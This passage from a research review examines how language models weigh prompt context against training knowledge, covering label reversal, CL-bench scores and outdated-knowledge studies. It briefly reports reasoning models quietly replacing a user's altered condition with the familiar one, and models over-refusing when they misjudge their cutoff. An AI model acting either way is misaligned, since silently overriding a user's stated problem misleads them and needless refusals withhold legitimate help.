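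Sun and colleagues found that instructions work less reliably when passages are longer and more realistic. They began with questions that have two published, conflicting answers and identified which one each model favoured. They then built five tasks from this material. In four, the model received one passage and had to copy the sentence that answers the question, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or give both the passage's answer and the memorised one. In the fifth, it received two conflicting passages and had to give an answer that reflected both. Some passages agreed with the model's favoured answer, while others contradicted it plausibly or implausibly. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible contradicting passage would attribute them to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

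The scores for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, on the four single-passage tasks show how much the task matters:

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | 78% | 80% | 81% |
| Answer from the passage alone | 87% | 70% | 42% |
| Answer from memory alone | 77% | 26% | 48% |
| Give both answers | 84% | 2% | 7% |

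(The first row measures overlap with an acceptable sentence, while the others give the share of completely correct choices.)

Contradictions did not reduce accuracy when the model only had to copy from the passage. They did on the other tasks, because the model sometimes relied on memory when it should have used the passage, or on the passage when it should have used memory. Even when told to rely on the passage alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned in training.

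Stronger instructions did not solve the problem. Telling Mistral-7B that it "must strictly" use its own knowledge raised its accuracy against plausible passages from 15% to 23%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options. The most forceful wording lowered the average score of OLMo2-7B, another open model, from 45% to 31%.

The very simple material in the 2026 study therefore probably helps explain why the model followed the prompt almost every time. The answer was the subject of a single short sentence, so the model had little to interpret. With a full passage and four answer options, the model has to work out what the passage implies, which gives its pretrained knowledge more opportunity to interfere.

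### Plausible errors and absurd ones

Plausibility had its clearest effect when models were supposed to ignore the passage. On the memory-only task, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. Accuracy followed the same order in all five open models. Plausible errors in a document are therefore more dangerous than blatant ones.

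When models were supposed to follow the passage, Qwen2.5-14B did much worse with implausible passages, but Mistral-7B did somewhat better. Adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right had more consistent effects on most models. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the passage-only task from 70% to 86% and cut its accuracy on the memory-only task from 26% to 4%. Repeating the original passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation also improved passage-only accuracy, and it reduced memory-only accuracy less.

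Newer models can also accept plausible errors about facts they know. The multiple-choice test by Luo and colleagues included 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models could reliably answer unaided. Each question came with a document supporting the most believable wrong option, and the models usually chose that option. They rejected the false answer more often on FaithEval, an older test whose passages contradict common sense. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept the right answer more often than the other three.

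The psychology documents misled the models most, and the models mentioned the conflict least often when reading them. In every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the memorised answer. This does not prove that noticing a conflict makes a model resist the document, since a glaring error could make both more likely.

The 2021 models also resisted some nonsensical substitutions. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number or date in a passage with a name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those in its training set. This resistance largely disappeared on unfamiliar questions.

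### The wording of the question

Small changes of wording can outweigh everything else in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues tried five ways of asking for a capital on all 31 models, leaving the false sentence unchanged. These included a plain question, "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The share of memorised answers changed by as much as 95 percentage points. Qwen3-32B gave the memorised capital 2% of the time after the plain question and 95% of the time after the "Of course" wording. The older GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points.

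The wording may matter because "Of course" normally introduces common knowledge, while "I learned that" suggests something new. The Pythia models almost always gave the context answer after "I learned that" when unrelated text separated the phrase from the false sentence. The researchers caution that they don't know which features of the wording are responsible.

Their negation test suggests that some "context answers" have little to do with the meaning of the context. They changed the false sentence to a true one, such as "The capital of Poland is not London", and compared the probabilities of the named city and the real capital. The smallest Pythia model still favoured the named city 97% of the time, so it was apparently just repeating a city it had seen. The largest model favoured it 9% of the time, down from 51% with the original sentence.

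These experiments gave models raw text to continue, without the formatting that chat models normally receive, and mostly looked at the next few tokens. The 95-point swings are therefore more a reason for caution about such tests than an estimate of how chatbots behave. Because results vary this much, a figure from one question format cannot describe how strongly a model relies on memory.

### Longer prompts

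Models often rely more on memory as a prompt gets longer, but this depends on what the extra text contains. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of true statements about other countries' capitals between the false sentence and the question. Six of the seven Pythia models then gave the false sentence's answer less often, and in the 410-million-parameter model the rate fell from 89% to 49%. The false sentence usually had the least influence when it was in the middle of the list of true statements.

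A paragraph on plant cells had less predictable effects. It lowered the rate of context answers by 39 percentage points in one of Mistral's Ministral-3 models and by 28 points in Qwen3-4B, but raised it from 29% to 93% in a mid-sized Pythia model. In the Pythia model, the rate was only 41% when the paragraph came before the false sentence, so that the false sentence was right next to the question. If models simply gave more weight to whatever they had read last, the rate would have been higher in this order, not lower.

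Unrelated or competing text can make a model fall back on its memory by diluting the statement that contradicts it, but length alone does not. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study by Chen, Zhang and Choi in which models read 50 to 100 retrieved passages supporting the context answer, and the share of memorised answers fell below 3.6%. The tests with filler text used at most 1,024 tokens, or a couple of pages, so they are weak evidence about prompts that contain whole books.

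### Differences between models

Larger models tended to give more memorised answers. Across the 31 models and six kinds of fact, Fouilhé and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of memorised answers (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The average correlation was 0.85 among the Qwen3 models without post-training, but only 0.20 in the GPT-2 family. Larger models also knew more of the facts, and a later section covers how much of the trend this explains.

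Post-training had no consistent effect on how often the models gave memorised answers. It lowered the share of these answers by an average of 13 percentage points in Qwen3, but raised it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. In the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, the share fell slightly. On book authors, it fell by 60 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and rose by 62 points in the Ministral-3 of the same size. The test did not let the reasoning models reason, so it may misrepresent how they normally respond.

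### The main factors

| Factor | Usual direction | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use one source | Towards that source | Strong. The effect was large in all five models of the 2026 study, but full passages still interfere. |
| Wording of the question | Either way, by up to 95 points | Strong that it matters in open models, but only for capital cities and raw text. No rule predicts the direction. |
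| Fluent passage instead of one sentence | Towards the context | Strong on direction, with the same result in 31 of 31 models. Weak on the cause, because fluent passages are also longer and more repetitive. |
| Repeating the claim | Towards the context | Moderate. Two studies agree, mostly on small or older models. |
| Clues to the original answer left in the passage | Towards memory | Moderate. A direct comparison exists for models from 2023 but not for current ones. |
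| Model has already given its own answer | Towards memory | Moderate. All five models moved this way, Gemini barely, but the prompt also announced a disagreement. |
| Second passage supporting the memorised answer | Towards memory | Strong for eight models from 2023. |
| Well-known fact | Towards memory | Fairly strong. It held clearly in four of five chat models and 17 of 31 open ones. |
| Implausible claim | Towards memory when the task calls for memory; otherwise mixed | Moderate. Six models agreed on the memory-only task. |
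| Unrelated or competing text in the prompt | Often towards memory | Weak. Results differ between model families, and the prompts were short. |
| Larger model | Usually towards memory | Moderate. The trend varies by family and partly reflects greater knowledge. |
| Post-training | Either way | Moderate evidence of large effects, with opposite signs in two families. |

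## Can a model follow examples and rules that depart from its training?

Many prompts give the model a rule instead of a fact. A rental agreement may count any part of a month as a full month, and a company's coding standard may number list items from 1, although Python numbers them from 0. Following such a rule is harder than repeating a false fact from the prompt, such as the wrong capital of a country, because the model has to apply the rule to cases the prompt doesn't mention.

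### Reversed labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with the labels swapped. In the sentiment task, the prompt contained 16 favourable film reviews labelled "negative" and 16 unfavourable ones labelled "positive", followed by a new review to label. The researchers did this for six tasks with two possible labels each, such as detecting hate speech, and scored every answer against the ordinary labels.

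Answers were still marked against the original labels, so a low score could mean that the model had followed the reversed demonstrations. Suppose a model normally labels 90 out of 100 reviews correctly. If it ignores the reversed demonstrations, it still scores about 90. If they confuse it so badly that it guesses, it scores about 50, since half of all guesses are right. If it follows them, it reverses its usual labels and scores about 10. Confusion alone can't push a score far below 50, so a score that low means the model has learned the reversed rule and applies it instead of the usual one.

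The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%. The actual drop was 84% of that maximum, so the model was applying the reversed rule to roughly five texts in six. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3 fell only to about the level of guessing, so the demonstrations had cancelled its preference for the usual labels without replacing it with the opposite one.

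Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with size, but their reasoning is partly circular. They classed every GPT-3 model as small because none reversed its answers, even though the largest has 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the middle-sized PaLM. The model families were also trained differently, and OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. Some of the apparent suddenness may also come from looking only at each model's top answer, which can stay the same while the probability of a reversed answer rises.

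Instruction tuning made PaLM less able to follow reversed labels. Even when every label in the prompt was reversed, the tuned models, Flan-PaLM, never scored clearly below 50% against the original labels. This can't be a general effect of instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned family and reversed most of its answers.

### Labels with no usual meaning

A second test removed the prior instead of opposing it. Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so a model could learn which was which only from the demonstrations. Small models did much worse than with ordinary labels, while large ones did only slightly worse. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM performed at chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. Extra demonstrations also helped the larger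 models more. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' results with arbitrary symbols.

The two tests are most useful together. If a model fails with "foo" and "bar", it can't learn the pairing from the prompt, which is enough to explain its failure with reversed labels. If it succeeds with "foo" and "bar" but fails with reversed labels, it can learn pairings, but the usual meanings of the words stop it from learning the reversed one.

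Flan-PaLM shows why this matters. The version with 8 billion parameters beat the untuned PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points on unrelated labels and almost caught up with the 62-billion version. Instruction tuning had therefore made it better at learning new labels from a prompt, and at the same time less willing to use familiar labels in a new way. (Symbol tuning, a later training method, has models practise on arbitrary labels like these.)

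### Reversed labels in small open models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the reversed-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The main evidence was a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of predictions. But the formula counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the reversed one. For a favourable review, these are POS and NEG, and no answer can match both, so even a model that reversed every label would score zero.

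After eight reversed demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the reversed label for 51.6% of the reviews in one film data set and 52.6% in another, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the second set, its accuracy was 92.5% with correctly labelled demonstrations and 47.4% with reversed ones. Like GPT-3, it followed neither rule much more often than the other after seeing reversed labels.

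This is weak evidence that small models can't go further. Eight demonstrations is a quarter of the number Wei and colleagues used for two-label tasks, and the effect was still growing. One reversed example lowered accuracy on the film reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The prompt also included an instruction to classify each review "as POS or NEG", which means using those words in their normal sense. More examples might have produced a real reversal, or the effect might have levelled off first, as it did in Kossen and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels.

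On one task, demonstrations with reversed labels improved accuracy. The model had to judge whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, and it was right 40.6% of the time with no demonstrations, 71.6% with eight whose labels were reversed, and 78.4% when the labels were correct. The model seems to have learned from the examples what kind of comparison to make, while largely disregarding their labels.

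### Altered versions of familiar problems

Reversing labels changes a convention that takes one word to express, whereas changing a rule of arithmetic affects every step of a calculation. In base 10, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine. Seven plus five is twelve, which is one nine and three, so the right-hand digit is 3 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 63.

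Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested models on this task in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), along with ten others that each changed one assumption of a familiar problem. One used a version of Python that numbers list items from 1. GPT-4 and the other models of the time could often do the altered tasks, but consistently did worse on them than on the standard ones. The researchers also asked simple questions to check whether a model had understood the change, such as which number comes next in base 9. Without this check, a wrong sum might just mean that the model did not know what base 9 was.

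Wrong answers can help show why a model failed. A model that answers 62 to the base-9 sum has correctly solved the familiar base-10 problem, which suggests that it used its usual procedure. If it answers 58, it has made some other mistake. A score that counts both only as errors doesn't distinguish between them.

Edited puzzles allow the same comparison in words. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. If the prompt gives the farmer a boat with room for everything, one crossing is enough. A model that still lists seven crossings has solved the original puzzle instead of the one in the prompt.

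Writing out the reasoning first does not always prevent this. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), Jang, Kim and colleagues edited competition mathematics problems and well-known puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. Models trained to reason at length often replaced the stated condition with the familiar one. Sometimes their reasoning mentioned the altered condition but treated it as a mistake, and they solved the problem the user had supposedly meant. People do mistype questions, so suspecting an error isn't absurd, but acting on that suspicion without telling the user is harmful.

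### New material: CL-bench

Base-9 sums and edited puzzles need only a sentence of explanation. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test learning from much longer material, as when a new employee might have to learn a 40-page procedure before starting work. It has 500 contexts, such as manuals, legal codes and sets of experimental data, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Inputs average about 10,400 tokens, and the longest is 65,000.

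Domain experts wrote the material so that models could not have memorised the answers. They used three methods:

- inventing it, for example a complete legal system for a fictional country;
- modifying something real, such as a historical event or a mathematical definition;
- drawing on very new or specialised sources that training data barely cover.

To check that this had worked, the researchers tested GPT-5.1 on 1,000 tasks with the contexts removed. It solved 0.9% of them.

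One context documents the software for a fleet of delivery drones. In the task, a user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that does not exist. The model should refuse, then give a safe sequence of commands using documented functions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro met two of the four requirements. It correctly refused, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or destination.

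Partly correct answers like this one score zero because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on the experts' list, which has 16.6 items on average. A model that met each requirement 96% of the time, with errors spread at random, would solve only about half of the tasks with lists of that length. The scoring code in Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench* repository also ignores the reasoning trace, so a requirement mentioned only in the reasoning counts as missed.

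GPT-5.1 had the best score in February 2026, at 23.7%. The ten models averaged 17.2%, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1%. GPT-5.1 also graded the answers. Two other models agreed with its grades more than 90% of the time, as did people who checked 100 of them. That is good agreement for this kind of grading, but with scores around 20%, the remaining errors could still shift them by a few points.

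### Which new material is hardest

Models did better when they could look up an explicit rule. All ten solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Legal advice was harder because the model had to identify the parties, weigh the evidence and reach a judgement. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on legal advice than on regulations. Both groups of tasks draw on the law, so general familiarity with the subject can't explain the gap.

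Models scored lowest on tasks that required them to work out a pattern from data or reason inside a simulated environment. They averaged 11.8% on these tasks, about 6 points below the other categories. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with contexts over 32,000. Longer contexts probably also contain more rules to follow, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

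### Ignored and misused context

Dou and colleagues labelled the errors in each failed answer. They used "context ignored" for answers that made no use of some relevant part of the material, and "context misused" for answers in which the model misread the material or combined parts of it incorrectly. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored context and 61.5% misused it, so at least one in six did both. Across the ten models, 55% to 66% of failed answers ignored context and 60% to 66% misused it. Between 33% and 46% also broke a formatting rule. Refusals were rare.

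The better models ignored less of the context than the others did, but misused about as much of it. Paying attention to the right passage and applying it correctly are evidently separate problems.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, looked at individual requirements instead of whole tasks. In their run, GPT-5.1 solved 22.6% of the tasks but met 76% of the requirements. They divided the requirements into content (what the answer states) and "specifications" (local rules on format, order, checks and the like). In one example, a model must find anomalies in a stream of events, and the documentation requires a log entry to include the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is missing. An answer that finds the missing number but leaves out the flag is wrong.

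About 55% of all requirements were specifications, 23% were content and the rest were unclear. But when a model failed a task by missing only one requirement, that requirement was a specification 75% of the time. Users' questions seldom hinted at these rules, 77% of which could be found only by reading the surrounding material. Only 0.4% of the rules could not be derived from the context.

The researchers then asked GPT-5.1 to list the local rules before answering. Its lists covered 94.4% of the experts' written specifications, which it had not been shown. The model could therefore usually find and state the rules when asked, even though it did not reliably apply them in an ordinary answer. Adding the list to the prompt, then having the model check its draft against the list and fix any violations, raised the share of solved tasks to 28.1%. Shuffling the lists so that tasks got the wrong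 ones lowered the score below its starting point, and using the same amount of computation for general criticism did not improve it. Twelve existing methods, most of them designed to improve retrieval or self-correction, raised the score by less than a point at best.

Many of the near misses therefore probably don't come from a lack of comprehension, but pretrained knowledge isn't the obvious cause either. A model may omit a required flag because it was trained on logs without such flags, or because the rule was on page 12 and nothing in the question referred to it.

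### How much does reasoning help?

More reasoning improved CL-bench scores only modestly. When Dou and colleagues raised GPT-5.1 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, its score rose 2.5 points, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Kimi K2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, gained 5.7 points on average from reasoning. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing on several kinds of task and got worse on some. Reasoning tended to help more with longer contexts.

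These gains are small compared with those in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Filbry and colleagues, where reasoning brought the best models close to an exact calculation. Those prompts gave the models all the relevant numbers, so they only had to apply a known procedure. In CL-bench, a model first has to find out which rules in a long document apply. If it overlooks one, its further reasoning is based on an incomplete set.

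### Everyday records: CL-bench Life

*CL-bench Life* (2026), by the same team, uses group chats, personal notes, bank statements and exercise logs, which are less orderly than manuals and legal codes. In one task, a model has to trace the planning of a book club dinner through a long chat in which the date and venue keep changing. In another, it has to compare workout logs from before and after an injury to tell real recovery from a plateau.

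| | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,899 | 405 |
| Average requirements per task | 16.6 | 13.2 |
| Average length | 10,400 tokens | 19,400 tokens |
| Best score at publication | 23.7% (GPT-5.1) | 19.3% (GPT-5.4) |
| Average of ten models | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Best model without the context | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Failures with ignored context | 55–66% | 35–45% |
| Failures with misused context | 60–66% | 76–84% |
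| Failures with format errors | 33–46% | 11–16% |

Misuse is by far the more common error in the everyday records. The models usually referred to the right material but drew the wrong conclusion from it. For example, given four months of bank statements, GPT-5.4 correctly identified convenience stores as the user's biggest recurring waste of money, but got the monthly totals wrong and misclassified cash withdrawals.

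GPT-5.4 did best on the longest contexts, solving 23.1% of the tasks with more than 32,000 tokens, so length was not the main obstacle. The hardest records were those people keep about themselves, such as fitness and health logs, where no model solved more than 10.4% of the tasks. Solving these usually requires finding a pattern across many entries.

The scores are low in large part because the marking is strict. GPT-5.4 met at least 60% of the requirements in about 77% of the tasks, but met all of them in only 19%. Changing the threshold barely affected the ranking of the models. The 77% figure may be more relevant to someone who wants a rough summary of a group chat, but the 19% figure matters more to anyone who plans to act on the answer without checking it.

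Reasoning helped more than in the first benchmark. GPT-5.4 solved about 15% of the tasks at a low reasoning setting and about 22% at its highest, though each further increase helped less. Models that reasoned at greater length did not always reason better. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved around 17% of the tasks with about 2,700 reasoning tokens each, while ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro used about 6,700 and solved around 15%. Repeated attempts also had limited benefit. On a sample of 50 tasks, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded rose little after the eighth, and the models often failed to repeat their successes.

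### Newer scores

The scores have risen slowly. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 22.2% on CL-bench Life, the best of twelve models, which averaged 14.5%. On the original CL-bench, Zhong and colleagues reached 28.1% in July 2026 by adding their checking procedure to GPT-5.1, the same model that had led in February.

Other procedures have produced gains of similar size. *From Context to Skills* (2026) had models turn each context into written skills before attempting the tasks, which raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8%. With the same method, the older GPT-4.1 reached 16.5%, slightly above the 15.8% that Gemini 3 Pro scored without it. *ContextGuard* (2026) raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 10.4% to 15.8% by having it audit its own answers in a structured way. *Context-CoT* (2026) instead trained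 the still smaller Qwen3.5-4B on reasoning grounded in the context, which raised its score from 9.1% to 12.9%. Training on the answers alone added little.

All of these models are older than GPT-6, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. But they show that a better procedure can raise an unchanged model's score by roughly 5 points, about twice what GPT-5.1 gained from more reasoning.

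### Pretrained habits or failure to understand?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes CL-bench as a measure of learning from context rather than recalling memorised facts. The near-zero scores without the context support this, since they show that memory alone can't solve the tasks. Memory can still interfere when the context is present. A model might apply a real country's contract law to the fictional one, and its answer would be as wrong as if it had misread the fictional statute.

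The published error labels mostly can't tell these apart:

| Label | Could pretrained knowledge be the cause? | Could poor understanding be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Context ignored | Yes, if the model used a familiar rule instead | Yes, if it overlooked the passage or did not see that it applied |
| Context misused | Yes, if it read a new rule as a familiar one | Yes, and this is the likelier cause where the material has no familiar counterpart |
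| Format error | Yes, if it kept to its usual style | Yes, if it missed or misread the formatting rule |
| Refusal | Unlikely | Yes, since models usually claimed that information was missing when it was in the context |

Only refusals can be clearly classified, and they make up at most about 3% of failures in either benchmark. *CL-bench Life* includes a misuse case that shows how hard the others are to classify. In a workplace chat, Alice had created the channel and set its working rules, while Clara made the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified Alice as the senior figure and Clara as her subordinate. It may have relied on a general expectation that whoever sets the rules is in charge, or it may have failed to track who decided what.

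*CLBench-V*, a related benchmark with images as well as text, separately scores finding information in the context, applying new information and learning new knowledge. One model scored highest on finding and learning, but another scored highest on applying, so the three are at least partly distinct abilities. A low score on any of them does not show whether pretrained knowledge interfered.

The modified contexts in CL-bench offer the best chance of finding out, because each has a real counterpart. Researchers could give a model the same task with the original document and with the modified one, then check whether its wrong answers on the modified version are the right answers for the original. A match would suggest that the model relied on pretrained knowledge, as the answer 62 does in the base-9 sum. If the model failed equally often on both versions, the task itself may be too hard. The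 invented contexts could serve as a further control, as "foo" and "bar" did for reversed labels, because they test whether a model can learn a new rule when no specific old one competes with it.

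## What happens when the world has changed since training?

In the studies so far, researchers mostly created conflicts by inventing false statements. In everyday use, conflicts probably arise more often because a fact has changed, such as when a company has a new chief executive or a function in a software library has a new name. The model's weights then support an outdated answer, and a current document in the prompt corrects it.

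### Why a model's knowledge is older than its cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date when its developer stopped collecting training text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that a model's knowledge often doesn't match the world as it was on that date. They measured how well models predicted the text of monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They call the best-predicted month the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. RedPajama, an open model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, was best at predicting the versions from 2019.

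The gap persists in newer models. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used the same method in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) and found that Llama-3.1-8B best matched May 2019, although its cutoff was December 2023. The test articles end in April 2023, which explains only eight months of the difference.

Cheng and colleagues found two causes in the training data. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, including copies of old Wikipedia articles on other sites. The software developers use to remove duplicates also misses near-copies, so several slightly different old versions of an article can survive. How often a version appears can therefore matter more than how recent it is.

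People also keep writing about events for years. A model with a December 2023 cutoff was trained on four years of text about 2019, but only a few weeks of text about December 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases of the form "In 2008" in the pretraining data of OLMo2, an open model with that cutoff. The most common year was 2008 in the main stage of pretraining and 2010 in a smaller final stage.

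A model may therefore have learned a new fact and still give the old one. *Set the Clock* (2024) tested models on 20,000 questions whose answers change over time. Models such as Llama 2, which has a 2022 cutoff, mostly gave answers from earlier years like 2019. Tuning them to use their latest knowledge improved their answers even when the question mentioned no date, which suggests that the weights already held many of the newer facts.

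Some models decline to answer instead. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), xAI's Grok-4 scored well on events from early 2021 to late 2024. On later events, its scores dropped and its refusals rose sharply, a pattern typical of models trained to decline questions about events after their stated cutoff.

### The current date

A model can't judge how old its knowledge is without some idea of today's date. van Adrichem and colleagues tested models' sense of the date by asking them for the current year and by looking at verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", while after a year in the distant future it should predict "will". The year in which present and future forms become more likely than past ones shows roughly where the model places the present. In 13 models without post-training, that year was within about ten months of the cutoff on average.

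This precision is surprising because the same models match much older versions of Wikipedia. The likely reason for the difference is that old text rarely conflicts with newer text over which tense to use for a recent year. A page from 2015 seldom mentions 2022, and when it does, it uses the future tense. But it names the chief executives of 2015 in the present tense, and those names conflict with the current ones.

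Across 351 target years, stating a date in the prompt changed the year that models gave when asked in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses in only 1.7%. A model can therefore give the right date when asked and still write about a recent year as if it were still in the future.

Mistakes about dates also affect users. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite 2025 accounts by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the software developer Simon Willison as evidence that models refuse too many requests when they misjudge their cutoff. Such a case is a knowledge conflict if the prompt included today's date or a news report and the model rejected it, because the weights then overrode the context. A model that had no date, document or search tool was just out of date.

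### Do models treat changeable facts differently?

A fact is mutable if it can change over time, as the holder of an office can but a person's birthplace cannot. Ideally, a model would accept news about a mutable fact more readily. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive every four years on average, and training ended two years ago. If changes occur at random, the chance of at least one since then is 1 − e^(−2/4), or 39%. The chance that a country's capital has changed might be 0.1%. Now suppose the prompt reports a change, and such a report is 20 times more likely if the change happened than if it didn't. By the odds rule from the section on demonstrations, the probability of a change rises to 93% for the chief executive but only 2% for the capital.

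Two studies from 2024 tested whether models respond to mutability in this way, and came to opposite conclusions. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, compared three kinds of fact:

- static facts;
- temporal facts, which they identified by repeated edits in Wikidata;
- disputable facts, which they took from Wikipedia articles where editors kept reversing each other's changes.

Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer in 78% of cases for static facts, 61% for temporal facts and 64% for disputable ones. The number of edits predicted resistance to the passage better than a subject's popularity did. The researchers concluded that retrieval works worst for the facts that change most.

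In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) hypothesised instead that mutable facts are easier to update, and their results supported this. They classified facts by relation type, so all facts about who holds a given office counted as mutable.

*Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both results and then applied each study's measures to the other's questions. The table shows its figures for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

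| Questions | Measure | Changeable facts | Fixed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA | Answers that switched to the passage's answer | 58% | 73% |
| DynamicQA | Memorised answers that the prompt replaced | 27% | 44% |
| MuLan | Answers that switched to the passage's answer | 80% | 70% |
| MuLan | Memorised answers that the prompt replaced | 52% | 39% |

The disagreement comes from the questions rather than the measures, and DynamicQA's way of identifying temporal facts looks like the weaker one. Of its 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had an edit count of just two, and the second edit may only have corrected a mistake. Some of its questions are about who directed a film, which doesn't change. The models also answered fewer than a quarter of its static and temporal questions correctly without a passage, which means many of the "updates" replaced a poor guess.

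MuLan's result is also uncertain. Its prompts began with "Imagine that", so models may have treated the new information as fiction. When Dey and colleagues ran the test on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, changeable facts were clearly easier to update than fixed ones only in the 4-billion-parameter version. In the other two, the rates for changeable and fixed facts differed by no more than one percentage point. The researchers consider the question open.

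Newer evidence suggests that models can recognise facts that can change but make little use of this. *When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) introduces WikiRecentChanges, a benchmark that pairs stable and recently changed facts from Wikidata with statements that contradict the model. According to the summary in *BlindToChange* (2026), models considered in their reasoning that a fact might have changed when it had, and almost never did so for stable facts. But this reasoning rarely affected the final answer.

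Presenting a claim as a recent change doesn't necessarily make a model more likely to accept it. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models false statements about capital cities. The 8-billion-parameter model gave the false capital 0.5% of the time after a plain statement and 2.4% of the time after wording such as "has just become the capital". In the smallest model, the same change lowered the rate from 48% to 4%.

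### Corrections from real documents

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov and colleagues used genuine text to test how models update their answers. They first asked models questions without a document. They kept the cases where the answer was wrong and contradicted the matching document, then asked those questions again with the document in the prompt. For example, a model might answer that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the document said it was cholera.

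Three open models kept their original answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and question set. That is far less often than in Longpre and colleagues' tests with altered passages. Llama 2 7B gave the document's answer in 77% of cases on average, but in another 21% it switched to a different wrong answer.

The model was more likely to keep its old answer when that answer also appeared in the document, an effect Kortukov and colleagues call "parametric bias". For example, one question asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, but the model kept its original answer, Beyoncé. Across the six question sets, having the old answer in the document raised Llama 2 7B's chance of keeping it by 4 to 11 percentage points.

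They also added the old answer to the prompt, after the words "Unrelated text". On one question set, this raised the share of cases in which Llama 2 7B kept its answer from 0.4% to 12%. Removing the old answer from documents where it occurred naturally had a smaller effect, lowering the rate by at most 1.8 points in any of the three models. Part of the effect may occur because a second candidate answer makes a document harder to read, whatever the model remembers. Adding a wrong name that the model had not given would help to separate this effect from that of memory.

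The bias matters for changing facts because pages about them often mention outdated answers. An article on an office usually names previous holders, and a product page may list old versions. For a set of questions with changing answers, Kortukov and colleagues found that the answer a model gave without the source page appeared on that page 23% to 33% of the time, depending on the model. Between 44% and 62% of those answers were wrong. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives a wrong remembered answer on roughly 10% to 21% of the pages.

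The main experiment mostly corrected errors, like the one about Tesla, rather than facts that had changed. It also gave each model one document that always contained the right answer. Real retrieval can return an outdated page, and then the model's weights may hold the newer fact. *ViAdminShift* (2026) cites evidence that outdated documents distract models from current information, and that several versions of a fact in one prompt mislead them.

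### Changes with wider consequences

A single event can change many facts. *ViAdminShift* uses Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform to test whether a model that knows about the reform also answers questions about individual wards correctly. Its passages come from real Wikipedia revisions or dated templates, so each one was true at its date. An old passage about a ward can still lead to a wrong answer about the present, even though it isn't misinformation.

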